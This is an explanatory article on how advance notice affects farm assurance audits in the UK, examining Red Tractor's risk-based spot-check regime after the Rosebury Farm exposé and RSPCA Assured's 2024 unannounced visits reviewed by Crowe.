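# Announced and unannounced audits in private farm assurance schemes

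## How farm assurance audits work and what advance notice means

Farm assurance is private certification for agriculture. A farm agrees to follow written standards and to let an outside inspector check that it does, and in return it may sell its produce under a label. An assurance scheme is the private body that sets the standards and licenses the label. The largest in the United Kingdom is Red Tractor, which began in 2000 and covers food safety, traceability, animal welfare and environmental protection. RSPCA Assured, which certifies farms against the welfare standards of the animal charity RSPCA, is smaller and stricter on welfare.

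Both schemes book most of their visits in advance. Animal-protection groups have filmed secretly on certified farms and concluded that a known date lets producers make conditions look better than usual. The schemes have responded by making more unannounced visits. The dispute is about what a farm can change before the inspector arrives. Anyone inspecting the treatment of software minds, if such minds ever existed, would face a similar problem, because whoever controlled the computers would also control what the inspector could see.

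### Who sets the standards, who audits and who pays

Each scheme writes its own standards. *Purpose, scope and value of farm assurance* (2026), a paper by the National Farmers' Union (NFU) and the levy-funded Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), divides schemes into foundational and enhanced. Foundational schemes set a baseline of legal requirements and accepted good practice. Enhanced schemes add stricter rules and may earn the farmer a premium. Red Tractor's core scheme is foundational, while RSPCA Assured is enhanced and says its members must meet an average of 760 individual standards.

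Red Tractor contracts out its farm audits to four certification bodies, according to its *About assessments*. A certification body checks farms against a scheme's standards and issues the certificate, and the person it sends is called an assessor. All four work under ISO 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products. Assessors may not visit farms where they have family or business ties, and after an assessor has made three routine visits to one site, a colleague must make the next.

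Food companies pay licence fees to use the Red Tractor logo, and these fees make up more than half of the scheme's income, according to Red Tractor's *Our Finances*. The scheme's roughly 40,000 farmers and growers typically pay it a royalty of £50 to £100, and they pay their certification body a separate fee. Because farms choose and pay their certification body, one with a reputation for harshness could in principle lose business to the other three, despite the rules on rotation and conflicts of interest.

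### The visit, and what follows a non-compliance

Red Tractor farms have a routine visit every 12 months in most sectors and every 18 months in the rest. RSPCA Assured visits every member once a year for about two and a half hours, according to its *When Will Your Assessment Take Place?*

Very few researchers have watched one of these visits. Roe, Buller and Bull shadowed assessors on five British farms in 2008 for *The performance of farm animal assessment* (2011). On a dairy farm, the assessor carried a 16-page booklet with 173 questions and hoped to finish in 90 minutes. He spent the first 45 minutes at the kitchen table reading medicine, feed and milk records before seeing the cows. Most assessors at the time earned a flat £60 or £70 per farm and tried to visit two or even three farms a day. Checking documents before animals seems to be common. Penn State Extension's *Animal Welfare Audits*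 describes the same order in the United States.

A non-compliance is a recorded failure to meet a standard. The assessor points it out but may not advise on how to fix it. Red Tractor usually gives the farm 28 days to show that it now complies. It does not allow this period for a major breach of a key standard, according to a progress report (Red Tractor, 2026). RSPCA Assured can accept a photograph, an invoice or a vet's note as evidence that a problem has been fixed, so a farm can often close a case without a second visit. Farms that do not fix the problem face suspension, during which they cannot sell their produce as assured, and then removal from the scheme. Between October and December 2025, Red Tractor suspended 533 members (about 1.3% of the membership) and revoked the certificates of 28 (about 0.07%), according to Red Tractor's *Our Standards*.

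Membership is voluntary in law, but suspension can do a farm serious harm because many supermarkets and processors buy only from certified farms. They have to show due diligence over what they sell, and a certificate saves each of them from running its own audit system. Roe and colleagues found that parts of the retail market were already closed to uncertified farms. Red Tractor put its share of dairy farms at 97.5% in 2023, according to *Assured Food Standards*, a ruling by the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA. A dairy farmer who loses the certificate may have nobody to sell to. In Farmers Guardian's *Farm assurance 'reset' required to rebuild farmers' confidence*, David Llewellyn, who led an independent review of the schemes, spoke of farmers living with "make or break" audits. These stakes give even honest farmers reason to dread the visit, and they give careless farmers reason to stage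 it by making conditions better for the inspection than they are on ordinary days.

### Notice as a scale

A farm knows the date of an announced audit beforehand, but learns the date and time of an unannounced one only when the assessor arrives. In practice, audits fall along a range between the two.

Farmers get the most notice when an audit is booked for a set date. Red Tractor's certification bodies usually give up to 28 days' notice and phone the farmer beforehand to explain how the day will go. Other audits come with a few days' notice or less. For its short-notice visits, Red Tractor gives less than 48 hours' notice.

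A farm can also know roughly when to expect an assessor without a call. On a 12-month cycle, the next routine visit has to fall within a short window around the anniversary. If that window were eight weeks wide, a farm could keep its sheds in order for those eight weeks and relax for the other 44. Leaving the exact day open would make it harder to stage good conditions for the audit, but still possible.

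A spot check, a short unannounced visit that covers some of the standards, can be predictable in a different way. Red Tractor's *Risk-based approach to assessments* explains that a poor routine result triggers a spot check, so the farm knows one is due but not on which day.

An assessor who arrives without warning still does not see the animals immediately, because someone has to come to the gate and the assessor has to follow biosecurity rules against carrying disease onto the site. The time between arrival and the start of the inspection is the access delay. On a large unit with several sheds, where staff have phones, half an hour at the gate gives them useful notice. If the assessor then reads the files first, staff have another 45 minutes before the assessor reaches the sheds. The assessor can easily avoid this extra delay by walking the sheds before reading the paperwork, since an official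 of one major scheme told Roe and colleagues that assessors may go round a farm in any order.

### What a farm can change, and how fast

The effect of a notice period depends on how long a farm needs to repair or hide each fault. These times vary between farms, but order-of-magnitude estimates are enough to compare them with the notice periods above.

| | In an hour | In a day | In a month |
|---|---|---|---|
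| Litter (the bedding on a shed floor) | Fork dry bedding over the wet patches | Clean out and re-bed a few pens | Replace the litter and mend the leak that wets it |
| Sick and injured animals | Carry out the dead, move the worst cases to a hospital pen | Call the vet, kill animals past treatment | Treat the milder cases, sell the weakest |
| Staff conduct | Tell everyone that an assessor is on site | Keep a rough handler off the rota | Retrain the team |
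| Records | Print a missing document, sign yesterday's checks | Fill in weeks of blank entries | Get a vet to write a new health plan |
| Buildings | Sweep, turn on the fans | Mend a gate or a drinker | Replace a floor or a ventilation system |

Some preparation for an announced audit improves the farm, and some is staged for the visit. If a farmer repairs a ventilation system because an audit is coming, the animals keep benefiting afterwards. Fresh straw over a wet floor lasts a few days, and a warning to staff may stop having any effect once the assessor leaves.

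Other faults can't be fixed within any realistic notice period. No farmer can put flesh back on a thin herd in four weeks, regrow bitten tails, or make a shed wider. Roe and colleagues describe farms with both kinds of fault. The dairy farmers' only paperwork lapse was having a set of government codes on screen but not on paper, and they could have printed these in minutes. On a pig unit, the assessor found bite marks and chewed tails, and the farmers kept their certificate by producing, within the 60 days then allowed, a plan for dealing with the problem. The same assessor had once withdrawn certification on the spot from a dairy farm whose cows were inexplicably thin.

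Some faults take a long time to correct, but a farm can hide them quickly by removing the affected animals. A farm with five badly lame cows out of 200 can send them away the day before the audit. A farm with 60 cannot do this without removing 30% of its herd. Notice therefore makes it much easier to hide rare cases of suffering than common ones. Inspections of Finnish food plants fit the general pattern that notice makes the most difference to faults that can be fixed quickly. In *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022) found a wider gap between announced and unannounced grades for staff clothing than for the upkeep of buildings.

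### Detection and deterrence

Unannounced visits can detect faults that exist on the day. They can also deter poor practice by causing farms to behave better on all days, including the great majority when nobody visits.

Detection has simple arithmetic. Suppose a fault is present a fraction f of the time, and n unannounced visits fall at random moments, independent of the fault and of each other. One visit misses the fault with probability 1 − f, and all n miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one visit meets the fault is therefore

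1 − (1 − f)^n

If a farm's litter is wet on 30% of days, one randomly timed visit has a 30% chance of finding it wet. Four such visits have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4) of finding it wet at least once, but at one visit a year they would take four years. A 95% chance would require nine visits.

If a worker hits animals in 1% of the hours of the year, the abuse occurs in about 88 hours, which is frequent from the animals' point of view. An assessor making four one-hour observations has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.99^4) of seeing it, and would need about 299 observations for a 95% chance. A hidden camera that runs day and night for two weeks records 336 hours and would have about a 97% chance of catching the worker if those hours were independent. Consecutive hours are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the gap is wide enough that a clean audit and footage of abuse from the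 same farm need not contradict each other, even if the assessor was competent and nobody staged anything. The footage alone does not show how often the abuse happens.

The formula overstates how likely real inspections are to find faults. It assumes that an assessor who encounters a fault will recognise and record it. If that happens only half the time, the 30% fault behaves like a 15% one, and four visits find it with probability 48% rather than 76%. The formula also assumes random timing, but assessors who come only on weekday mornings will never see what happens at night. Most importantly, it assumes that faults don't disappear because of the visit. If the farm can hide a fault in an hour and has two hours' notice, f on the day of inspection is zero and extra visits add nothing. Staff conduct is the hardest case because violence is intermittent, stops in front of a stranger, and takes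 no time to conceal.

Deterrence is harder to quantify because it depends on what farmers believe. A farmer who weighs costs will compare the saving from leaving a fault alone with the expected cost of being caught. If a supermarket contract is at stake, even a small chance of being caught might be enough to deter them. The 28-day grace period weakens this deterrent. For an ordinary non-compliance, being caught often costs only the repair, which the farmer would have had to pay for anyway, so there is little to lose by waiting for the assessor to find it. Unannounced audits therefore deter best where a first offence already carries a real penalty.

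Announced audits also deter, but only problems that a farm cannot hide or correct before the visit. An audit every March gives a farmer a reason to feed the cows properly all winter, because underfeeding would still show, but no reason to handle them gently in July.

Deterrence also makes the results of unannounced visits hard to interpret. A low count of non-compliances cannot show by itself whether the threat of visits led farms to improve or the visits were too few and too short to find the problems.

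### The rule for public inspectors

Governments also inspect farms, but in the European Union the default is to give no warning. Article 9(4) of *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires authorities to carry out official controls, meaning checks on compliance with food, feed and animal welfare law, "without prior notice". They may give notice only where it is "necessary and duly justified" for the control to take place.

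The EU rule on advance notice binds public authorities, not private schemes, and it leaves room for appointments. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/625* (2024) distinguishes an inspection, which checks directly whether something complies at a given moment, from an audit, which examines whether a system of procedures works. The Commission considers that audits often need notice because both sides have to prepare. A farm assurance visit combines the two, and the case for an appointment is good for the review of paperwork but much weaker for the inspection of the sheds.

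The notice given for public farm inspections in Britain depends on what is being checked. The Welsh Government's *When the Inspector calls* (2026) tells farmers to expect about five working days' notice for most checks under its new farm payment scheme. Animal welfare inspections are broadly unannounced to protect their validity, with at most 48 hours' notice in exceptional cases. In England, the Environment Agency's *Intensive pig and poultry farm inspections* (2016) allows up to 14 days' notice for checks on slurry stores, drains and records. A farmer can change little about a slurry store in that time, but can make substantial changes to the records.

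Article 9(1) of the regulation also requires authorities to take the results of private assurance schemes into account, where appropriate, when they decide how often to inspect. According to NFU and AHDB, an assured dairy farm in the UK gets an official hygiene inspection every ten years, and a non-assured one every six months to two years. Between official inspections, the scheme's assessor checks the assured farm, usually by appointment.

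## Red Tractor after Rosebury Farm

On 30 July 2018 the campaign group Animal Equality released film of workers abusing pigs at Rosebury Farm, a Red Tractor member in Dunstable, Bedfordshire. The farm had passed an announced audit earlier that month. Red Tractor expelled it, and said in September that it would spot-check farms with poor audit results.

### The filming and the inspections

Animal Equality filmed for about three months. *Breaking! Violence and neglect filmed on a Red Tractor approved pig farm* (Ivens, 2018) gives the group's account of the footage. A worker swung piglets by a back leg and smashed their heads against a wall, and one kept kicking for at least ten seconds. Staff loading pigs for slaughter repeatedly shocked them with an electric prod, often in the side or neck. Dozens of dead piglets lay on the floor of the farrowing shed, where the sows give birth, and live piglets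 were stuck in crates with dead siblings. The farm was the sixth Red Tractor pig farm where the group had filmed suffering in under a year.

Red Tractor's auditors inspected and approved the farm in July, during the filming, according to the trade magazine The Grocer. Later that month Animal Equality gave its footage to Red Tractor, the RSPCA and the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency. An unannounced visit less than four weeks after the July approval found several more breaches, and Red Tractor withdrew the certificate. Veganuary's *Pigs Found Tortured at Another Red Tractor Certified Farm* places that visit on the Wednesday before the story came out. The farmer apologised and admitted "shortcomings".

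Farmers Weekly's *Pig farm investigation raises concerns over Red Tractor scheme* reports that Rosebury passed five announced inspections in the year before the exposé. Four of the five were probably visits by the farm's own vet. Every Red Tractor pig unit has a vet visit each quarter and one independent audit a year, according to Farmers Weekly's *Top tips to pass a pig farm assurance scheme audit*. The NFU also counts five visits a year, shared between the vet and an independent assessor. If Rosebury followed the normal pattern, a certification body audited it once that year, in July. The record would then reflect less badly on the auditors than the figure of five suggests, and worse on the vet.

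The July approval doesn't prove that anyone staged the audit. Workers use a prod when they load a lorry, so an assessor who came on another day would have missed it with or without notice. An assessor could also easily miss the killing of a piglet, which takes seconds. Notice matters more for dead piglets, which lie on the floor until somebody picks them up, because a farm that knows the date can remove them that morning. Crowding is harder to hide because the farm needs somewhere else to put the pigs. Animal Equality filmed large pigs lying on top of each other in small pens. If the pens were that full in the week of the audit, the assessor either saw them and thought them acceptable or did not look.

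Red Tractor may also have allowed some of what the cameras recorded. Its spokesperson told Pig World that farmers trained by their vet could lawfully kill very sick animals by "an internationally recognised method", and that the few who broke the rules were "cheating the system". In 2018, an assessor who saw a trained worker kill a dying piglet by hitting it against a wall might have recorded nothing. The scheme's pigs board has since taken the stricter view that the law requires mechanical methods except in exceptional emergencies, according to Red Tractor's *Pigs Sector Chair Update* (2025).

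The two July visits are the closest the case comes to showing whether advance notice affects what an audit finds, but the comparison is weak. The second visit was unannounced, but it also took place after Red Tractor had seen the footage and knew what to look for. Either difference could explain the extra breaches found on the second visit.

### What "one in a thousand" counted

Critics at the time said that unannounced inspections were rare, citing a figure of one in a thousand. Farmers Weekly and Veganuary applied this figure to farms, but John Flack, a Conservative member of the European Parliament, applied it to inspections in a quotation in the same Farmers Weekly article. The figure was based on a count, published by The Times and repeated by The Grocer, that 50 of the 60,000 inspections Red Tractor carried out each year were unannounced.

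So the figure was for inspections, and the exact ratio was one in 1,200. The version about farms is also nearly right, because Red Tractor had about 46,000 members, and 50 visits to 50 different farms would have reached one farm in 920. If the scheme had chosen farms at random, a typical member could have expected an unannounced visit about once every 900 years.

Short-notice visits were much more common. In 2017 about 1,000 farms had an extra visit with either no notice or at most 24 hours, according to Farmers Weekly's *Red Tractor’s new inspection regime*. If the two counts describe roughly the same period, some 950 of those farms had up to a day's warning. In November 2017 MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, reporting on a scandal at a meat-processing plant, criticised Red Tractor for giving 30 minutes' warning before even its unannounced checks.

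### How the regime works

Jim Moseley, then Red Tractor's chief executive, announced the new regime on 10 September 2018. FarmingUK's *Red Tractor introduces more unannounced inspections* reports that the scheme had been developing it for 12 months, so the work began long before the Rosebury footage came out. The exposé can only have sped up the work, although the Irish Farmers Journal presented the regime as a consequence of it. Undercover filming in general may well have prompted the regime, since work on it began at about the time Animal Equality started its run of six farms.

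Pig farms came under the regime in November 2018. Poultry farms followed in April 2019, according to The Poultry Site's *New inspection regime to be rolled out to poultry sector* (2018), and dairy farms also followed in 2019. Beef and lamb farms were not included.

The process starts with the routine audit, which the farm still books. The assessor reports any non-compliances to Red Tractor, whose internal system gives each one a weight. Rough handling of livestock weighs more than a missing farm map, and a gap in the records of animal movements more than a gap in the complaints book. The weights measure reputational risk. Red Tractor told Pig World that it had assessed how much a breach of each standard would harm its reputation and how it could defend itself. Footage of cruelty is very damaging to a food label, so welfare faults of that sort weigh heavily. Slow, undramatic harm might carry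 less weight than its effect on the animal warrants.

Red Tractor keeps the weights secret, even from its assessors, to keep the assessors impartial. An assessor who does not know the threshold cannot quietly leave out one non-compliance to keep a farm below it. The farm also cannot lower its rating by fixing the fault afterwards. This partly offsets the leniency of the 28-day grace period, because a fault can now lead to a second visit as well as a repair.

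The next steps depend on the farm's category. A farm with no non-compliances carries on as before, and a farm with a few minor ones has 28 days to correct them. A farm with many, or with serious ones, has to correct them, pay for a spot check and return a questionnaire, all within 28 days. If the payment or the questionnaire is late, the farm loses its certificate until it arrives. Pig World's 2019 outline of the rules also included a middle category, for farms that might get less notice than usual of their next visit.

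On the questionnaire, the farmer lists the farm's routines, such as milking, weaning, market days and regular vet visits, and says when the sheds are likely to be empty. The farmer also names at least three people the assessor can phone. Red Tractor's stated purpose is to avoid disruption and wasted journeys. Assessors could also use the answers to arrive on a day when staff are moving animals and rough handling is most likely, but the farm would still have paid for the visit and be expecting it.

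If nobody is at the farm and nobody answers the phone, the assessor waits for at least an hour and leaves a card before going, and the farm pays for another attempt. The wait helps only a farmer who is hiding on site and uses the time to tidy up. Hiding is still a poor tactic, because Red Tractor told Pig World in 2019 that it would class such a visit as failed.

The spot check may cover any of the standards, including paperwork. A farm that has improved returns to the normal cycle, perhaps with less notice of its next visit; otherwise, Red Tractor suspends it. To be reinstated, the farmer has to put everything right, pay for a second spot check and fill in a new questionnaire. A poor result at the second spot check ends the membership. Red Tractor can also suspend a farm without a spot check if the farmer refuses or unreasonably delays a visit, if the assessor finds an excessive number of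 faults, or if the same fault recurs at successive visits.

### The results so far

The first figures came from the pig sector after nine months. Red Tractor's *Most pig farms unaffected by new inspection approach* (2019) reports that assessors had carried out more than 1,400 audits and just over 20 spot checks, and that 90% of members had seen no change. All but one of the spot checks "took place successfully", which means that the visits happened but doesn't show that the farms passed. The other 10% of members would be about 140 farms, roughly seven times the number of spot checks. Some of the farms without a spot check may have been waiting for one, and some may have been in the middle category.

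Red Tractor's list of the faults that most often led to a spot check included sick pigs left without prompt treatment, too little drinking water, worn floor slats and unlocked bins of dead animals. A farmer can lock a bin in seconds, and the farms that failed on this point had usually had weeks of notice. This suggests that the regime catches careless farmers more readily than deceitful ones.

By the summer of 2022 assessors had made 350 spot checks on pig farms. Red Tractor (2022) reported that 9% of them, or about 32, led to suspension and that two farms lost their membership. Suspensions were more common on dairy farms. Red Tractor's *Dairy Technical Briefing* (2022) reported 1,052 spot checks, of which 16%, or about 168, led to suspension, and 21 farms lost their membership. Over the roughly three years that the regime had been running, the two sectors together averaged about 450 unannounced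 visits a year, compared with about 50 a year across the whole scheme before 2018.

Over the same period the average number of non-compliances at a pig audit fell sharply:

| Year (November to October) | Average per pig audit |
|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 3.3 |
| 2017/18 | 3.1 |
| 2018/19 (regime begins) | 2.1 |
| 2019/20 | 1.6 |
| 2020/21 | 1.2 |

Red Tractor credits the regime with this improvement, and the timing is consistent with that. The average barely changed in the year before the regime began, then fell by a third in its first year. But assessors recorded nearly all of these non-compliances at announced audits. A farm that does badly at an announced audit now gets a second visit and may lose its certificate, so farmers have more reason both to keep good conditions all year and to clean up in the week before the audit. Either would lower the average. Assessors may also have become more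 reluctant to record a non-compliance now that a farmer might lose the certificate over it.

The spot checks are somewhat better evidence, because farmers did not know the date. Most of the farms that Red Tractor had identified as poor performers kept their certificates after these checks. But the farmers knew a visit was due, so the result is evidence of how they behave for some weeks when they expect a check, not of how they behave a year later.

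More recent figures from Red Tractor cover suspensions and complaints instead of spot checks. In 2017 the scheme suspended 1,885 farms, about 4% of its members, and later removed 266 of them. It made 533 suspensions between October and December 2025. If that quarter was typical, the annual total would be about 2,100, or roughly 5% of a smaller membership. These totals are a crude measure because they cover every sector and every reason for suspension, including overdue paperwork, and they don't show that serious failures have become rarer.

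Campaigners have continued to film on farms. Viva!'s *Red Tractor Overview* describes hidden-camera investigations in 2019 at Hogwood, a pig farm, and Gravel Farm, an intensive turkey unit. The regime already covered both sectors, and both farms had Red Tractor approval when filming began. Later filming on Red Tractor dairy farms raised the same doubts. These few investigations can't show how common abuse is, but each found abuse that the scheme's own visits had not.

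### Would the regime have caught Rosebury?

Judging by what is public, the regime would probably not have picked out Rosebury. It would have done so only if the July assessor had recorded many non-compliances or some heavily weighted ones. The farm's approval does not rule this out, because a farm can pass with several non-compliances as long as it corrects them. But the average pig audit that year produced 3.1 non-compliances, and Red Tractor has flagged fewer than 10% of pig farms in every year since. With a typical result, Rosebury would have stayed on its usual cycle of booked visits. The abuse on film was of the kind that carries the greatest weight, but it would have counted only if an assessor had seen and recorded it.

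The problem extends beyond one farm because Red Tractor uses the results of announced audits to decide where to send unannounced visits, so problems that the announced audits miss don't trigger a visit. Take two imaginary farms, with invented weights for each problem and a spot check for any farm that scores 10 or more. On the first, the assessor finds wet bedding (4), a sharp edge on a pen (3) and an unlocked bin of dead animals (3), so the farm gets a spot check. On the second, staff hit the pigs most days (10) and the bedding is just as wet (4), but before the audit the manager warns the staff and puts down fresh straw. The assessor finds only a missing map (1). The second farm is much worse for the pigs, but it isn't visited again until next year's announced audit.

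A farm that hides its faults well at its announced audit every year may never have an unannounced one. It has no reason to fear one, so the regime does not deter it. Red Tractor also cannot learn from the regime how many such farms there are, because it makes its unannounced visits to the farms that hid their faults badly.

Moseley argued for targeting because most farms do not need the extra attention. He told Farmers Weekly, in *Red Tractor to tighten on-farm inspection regime*, that audit data made it easy to spot the farms that did, and that 99.5% of members were already doing "a great job". That figure is hard to reconcile with the 4% of members the scheme had suspended that year, although it is close to the share it had not expelled. The better arguments for targeting are that the farms that cause the extra work pay for it, and that farmers with good records are spared unannounced visits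 during milking.

Targeting is also efficient, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 farms have serious faults on ordinary days, and that half of these hide them completely at announced audits. The scheme flags 100 farms, including the 50 that don't hide their serious faults and 50 decent farms that did badly on the day of the audit. It can make 100 unannounced visits a year, and each visit finds any serious faults present.

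| How the scheme uses 100 visits | Bad farms found that hide nothing | Bad farms found that stage well |
|---|---|---|
| All to flagged farms | 50 | 0 |
| All at random | 5 | 5 |
| 80 to flagged farms, 20 at random among the rest | 40 | about 1 |

If detection were the only aim, Red Tractor would be right to target flagged farms. Moving 20 visits to farms with good records would miss ten bad farms and find one. The real loss would be smaller, since the assessor has already seen the flagged farms at their routine audit and knows that something is wrong. The case for making some visits at random rests on deterrence and measurement. Every farm that stages well would face about a 2% chance of an unannounced visit each year, up from zero, and that may be enough to worry about if the penalty is losing its buyer. After five years, the scheme would also have made 100 surprise visits to farms with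 good records. If five or six of those farms turned out to be bad, it would have its first estimate of how common staging is. Red Tractor's current account of the regime does not describe any random selection of this kind.

### Other ways to choose a farm

Red Tractor has one way to find problems at a farm that looks good on paper, which is to act on a report. A report led to its unannounced visit to Rosebury. In its 2022 dairy briefing, Red Tractor conceded that inspections cannot always detect a breach and pointed readers to its confidential reporting line. Workers are much harder to fool than assessors because they see what happens between inspections. Between mid-August and mid-October 2025, Red Tractor received 12 reports of welfare concerns about pig producers. Three led to suspensions, one of which lasted less than 24 hours.

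Short suspensions are not new. In *Farm banned by Red Tractor for pig cruelty supplies meat to major wholesalers*, Dalton (2020) reported a remark by Andrew Knight, a veterinary professor who reviewed the Rosebury footage, that other farms had regained their certificates soon after losing them. Critics should take seriously the Red Tractor pigs board's reason for keeping suspensions short, which is that suspension can itself harm welfare, presumably because pigs that a farmer cannot sell keep growing in the same pens. A bigger limitation is that reporting depends on somebody being willing to speak or film, and there may be nobody to do so on a family farm where the only witnesses are the family.

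Buyers can also order their own unannounced visits. In 2025 the meat company Cranswick commissioned an independent vet to review its welfare standards, and the review included unannounced visits to 20 pig farms.

The usual objection to surprise visits for everyone is practical. Ian Stevenson, who ran the body behind Northern Ireland's beef and lamb scheme, told the Irish Farmers Journal that most of its members farmed part-time and would not be at home when an assessor called. This is a fair point for a part-time farmer with 30 cattle, but it is much less persuasive for a pig unit with staff or a dairy herd that somebody milks twice a day. Government hygiene inspectors in England and Wales already make most of their dairy visits without an appointment, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Manual for Official Controls*. All but one of Red Tractor's first 20 or so spot checks on pig farms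 went ahead.

Red Tractor is now considering whether to rely more on the results of announced audits. In 2018 Moseley ruled out visiting compliant farms less often, because consumers would expect an inspection at least once a year. By March 2026 Red Tractor agreed in principle with longer gaps between visits for farms with good audit records, and planned to try risk-based options in the pig sector first. That summer its dairy committee was exploring lighter audits for consistently strong performers and closer scrutiny of repeat offenders (Red Tractor, 2026). Farmers have pressed for a smaller audit burden, and the scheme has also proposed dropping a third of its beef and lamb requirements (FarmingUK, *Red Tractor proposes one-third cut to Beef & Lamb requirements*, 2026).

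Longer gaps would make the selection problem worse. A farm that passes by cleaning up before an audit already escapes the extra visits, and under the new approach it would escape some of the routine ones too. Much depends on what Red Tractor counts as a good record. For 2027 to 2030, Red Tractor's *Pigs Scheme* lists "farm profiling" among the ideas to explore, with live monitoring as a longer-term possibility. If a profile only summarises past audits, it will miss the same problems those audits missed. Death rates, medicine purchases and the injuries that vets find at the slaughterhouse build up over months, and a farmer can do little about them in the week before a visit.

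## RSPCA Assured and its 200 unannounced visits

In the summer of 2024, assessors made unannounced visits to more than 200 sites certified by RSPCA Assured. The RSPCA, which owns the scheme, ordered the visits after campaigners released film of dead and injured animals from dozens of farms, most of them members. Unlike Red Tractor's spot checks, which go to farms that did badly at an announced audit, these visits went to a random sample that included farms with clean records, so they could show what announced audits miss. Crowe, the accountancy firm that oversaw the visits, concluded that they found about as much as announced audits did, but the published figures support a narrower conclusion.

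### The films and the calls to end the scheme

The campaign group Animal Justice Project filmed at free-range egg farms in the scheme between September 2023 and January 2024, according to The Ecologist's *'Horror' at RSPCA Assured farms revealed*. At one of them, Harper Farm, the group's installed cameras and a drone recorded no hens going outside. Animal Justice Project's *Cage Free Exposed* reports that the popholes, the hatches between the shed and the range, stayed shut on four separate days. An announced audit would probably miss this, because a farmer can open the popholes in minutes.

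Animal Rising, another campaign group, published a much larger investigation on 9 June 2024, based on 60 visits to 45 farms over four months. Ayesha Smart, a barrister who reviewed the material for the group, counted 280 breaches of legal standards and 94 breaches of welfare codes, according to 33 Bedford Row's *Ayesha Smart* (2024), a notice from her chambers. Her count, an average of more than six alleged legal breaches per farm, is one lawyer's opinion of campaigners' film and not a court's finding. Plant Based News' *Chris Packham Calls On RSPCA To Suspend ‘Assured’ Welfare Label* lists dead and dying animals left in the barns among the worst and most frequent breaches.

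RSPCA Assured replied that welfare breaches on its farms were "very rare", according to The Grocer. Chris Packham, the broadcaster who was then the RSPCA's president, called the footage "indefensible" and wanted the scheme suspended, but the RSPCA kept it running. Brian May, the Queen guitarist, resigned as a vice-president, and Packham and the former Green MP Caroline Lucas later left too. On 26 September, 60 organisations and several celebrities asked the RSPCA in an open letter to end the scheme (Speare-Cole, 2024, *RSPCA reviewing farm animal welfare certification amid claims system failing*).

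The letter accused the scheme of failing to protect the animals on its farms and of misleading the public into thinking that farming without cruelty is possible. Inspection results are relevant only to the first complaint. Several of the signatories oppose animal farming altogether and would still object to a scheme whose audits caught every welfare problem.

### The return to the filmed farms

RSPCA Assured sent its own assessors back to the farms in Animal Rising's film. Eight of the 45 farms were not members. The RSPCA then identified three more member farms that Animal Rising had mislabelled, which brought the number investigated to 40. RSPCA Assured's *Trustees' Report and Accounts* (2024) gives the number as 37.

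The assessors recorded 90 non-compliances at 22 of the 40 farms. The scheme expelled three farms and imposed lesser sanctions on nine, ranging from advice and formal warnings to extra unannounced visits. The RSPCA nevertheless said that most of the allegations were "not evident on investigation".

That is weak evidence against the film. Animal Rising filmed for four months before publishing anything, so many scenes must have been weeks or months old when an assessor arrived. Somebody would have removed a dead pig by then, and a sick one would have recovered or died. The claim that breaches were "very rare" is also hard to reconcile with penalties for 12 of 40 farms, although Animal Rising may have chosen farms where it expected to find trouble.

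### What Crowe's visits found

The RSPCA also commissioned Crowe to review the whole scheme. Crowe's *RSPCA Assured*, a summary dated October 2024, covers management as well as farms, but its main evidence is the unannounced visits. Crowe chose a random sample of 225 sites that matched the scheme's mix of species, and assessors completed visits to 200 of them. At most of the other 25, they found no RSPCA Assured animals. The rest refused them entry or did not let them in within the time allowed, generally an hour.

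On half the visits, either a specialist audit company working for Crowe inspected the farm or a Crowe employee watched an RSPCA Assured assessor do so. The scheme's assessors made the other visits without an outside observer, and Crowe checked the paperwork afterwards. The statement in RSPCA Assured's accounts that Crowe itself visited and assessed 200 farms is therefore wrong.

The table sets the results beside those from the farms that Animal Rising had filmed.

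| | Random sites (Crowe) | Filmed farms (RSPCA Assured) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites assessed | 200 | 40 |
| Non-compliances in total | 294 | 90 |
| Average per site | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Sites with none | 50% | 45% |
| Sites with five or more | 7% | about 13% |

Two of the randomly selected sites stood out for their non-compliances, with 14 at a laying-hen farm and 16 at a salmon farm. The 200 sites held about 22.5 million animals, a figure the RSPCA repeated in its response, and about 18 million of these were salmon or trout. The number of animals does not strengthen the evidence, because the sample is still 200 sites.

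The RSPCA and the trade press gave more prominence to the finding that 93% of sites had fewer than five non-compliances out of more than 500 standards. Five is an arbitrary threshold. RSPCA Assured requires a farm to meet every standard before it can join, and half the sites failed at least one of those checked on the day. Dividing by 500 also makes any fault look small, even one as serious as a hen farm leaving its injured birds untreated.

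The filmed farms did only somewhat worse than the random ones. They may have been fairly ordinary farms filmed at their worst moments, or a visit of a few hours may be a poor way to tell a bad farm from a decent one. Crowe could have helped to settle this by sending the outside auditors to some of the filmed farms and comparing their reports with the film, but it visited none of them.

### Whether the two sets of counts are comparable

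Crowe's most important finding is that the results of the unannounced visits were "consistent with" those of planned visits. Crowe inferred that announced audits were already detecting non-compliances and that there was no wider welfare problem behind them. But the unannounced visits used a shorter checklist, which concentrated on the Five Domains (nutrition, environment, health, behaviour and mental state) and left out some of the standards on records.

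When unannounced visits use a shorter checklist than announced audits, comparing the total number of faults can hide a real difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that announced audits find an average of 0.7 faults in the records and 0.8 in the sheds, while unannounced visits, which check fewer records, find 0.2 and 1.3. Both totals are 1.5, but the unannounced visits found over 60% more faults in the sheds.

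Paperwork problems can also make the scheme look worse in the comparison. Salmon sites had the highest average, at six non-compliances each, largely because two of them lacked welfare data or had records that assessors could not verify. With a few days' notice, staff might have found the right files. Some non-compliances at unannounced visits may therefore reflect the absence of the person who manages the records rather than poor fish welfare.

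Crowe also wrote that the numbers had not differed "in proportion" to those from regular assessments, which may mean Crowe allowed for the shorter checklist. Its summary doesn't give the number of standards checked or the average at announced audits, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

The kinds of fault reveal more than the totals. On poultry farms, assessors often found too few straw bales, which give the birds something to peck at. Laying hens had problems with wet litter and with access to the range, the same complaint that Animal Justice Project made about Harper Farm. If farms stage anything for announced audits, it would probably be quick fixes such as fresh bales and dry bedding, so assessors would probably record these faults less often when the farm knows the date. RSPCA Assured could check this because it has reports from both announced and unannounced visits, but Crowe's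 summary compares only the overall results.

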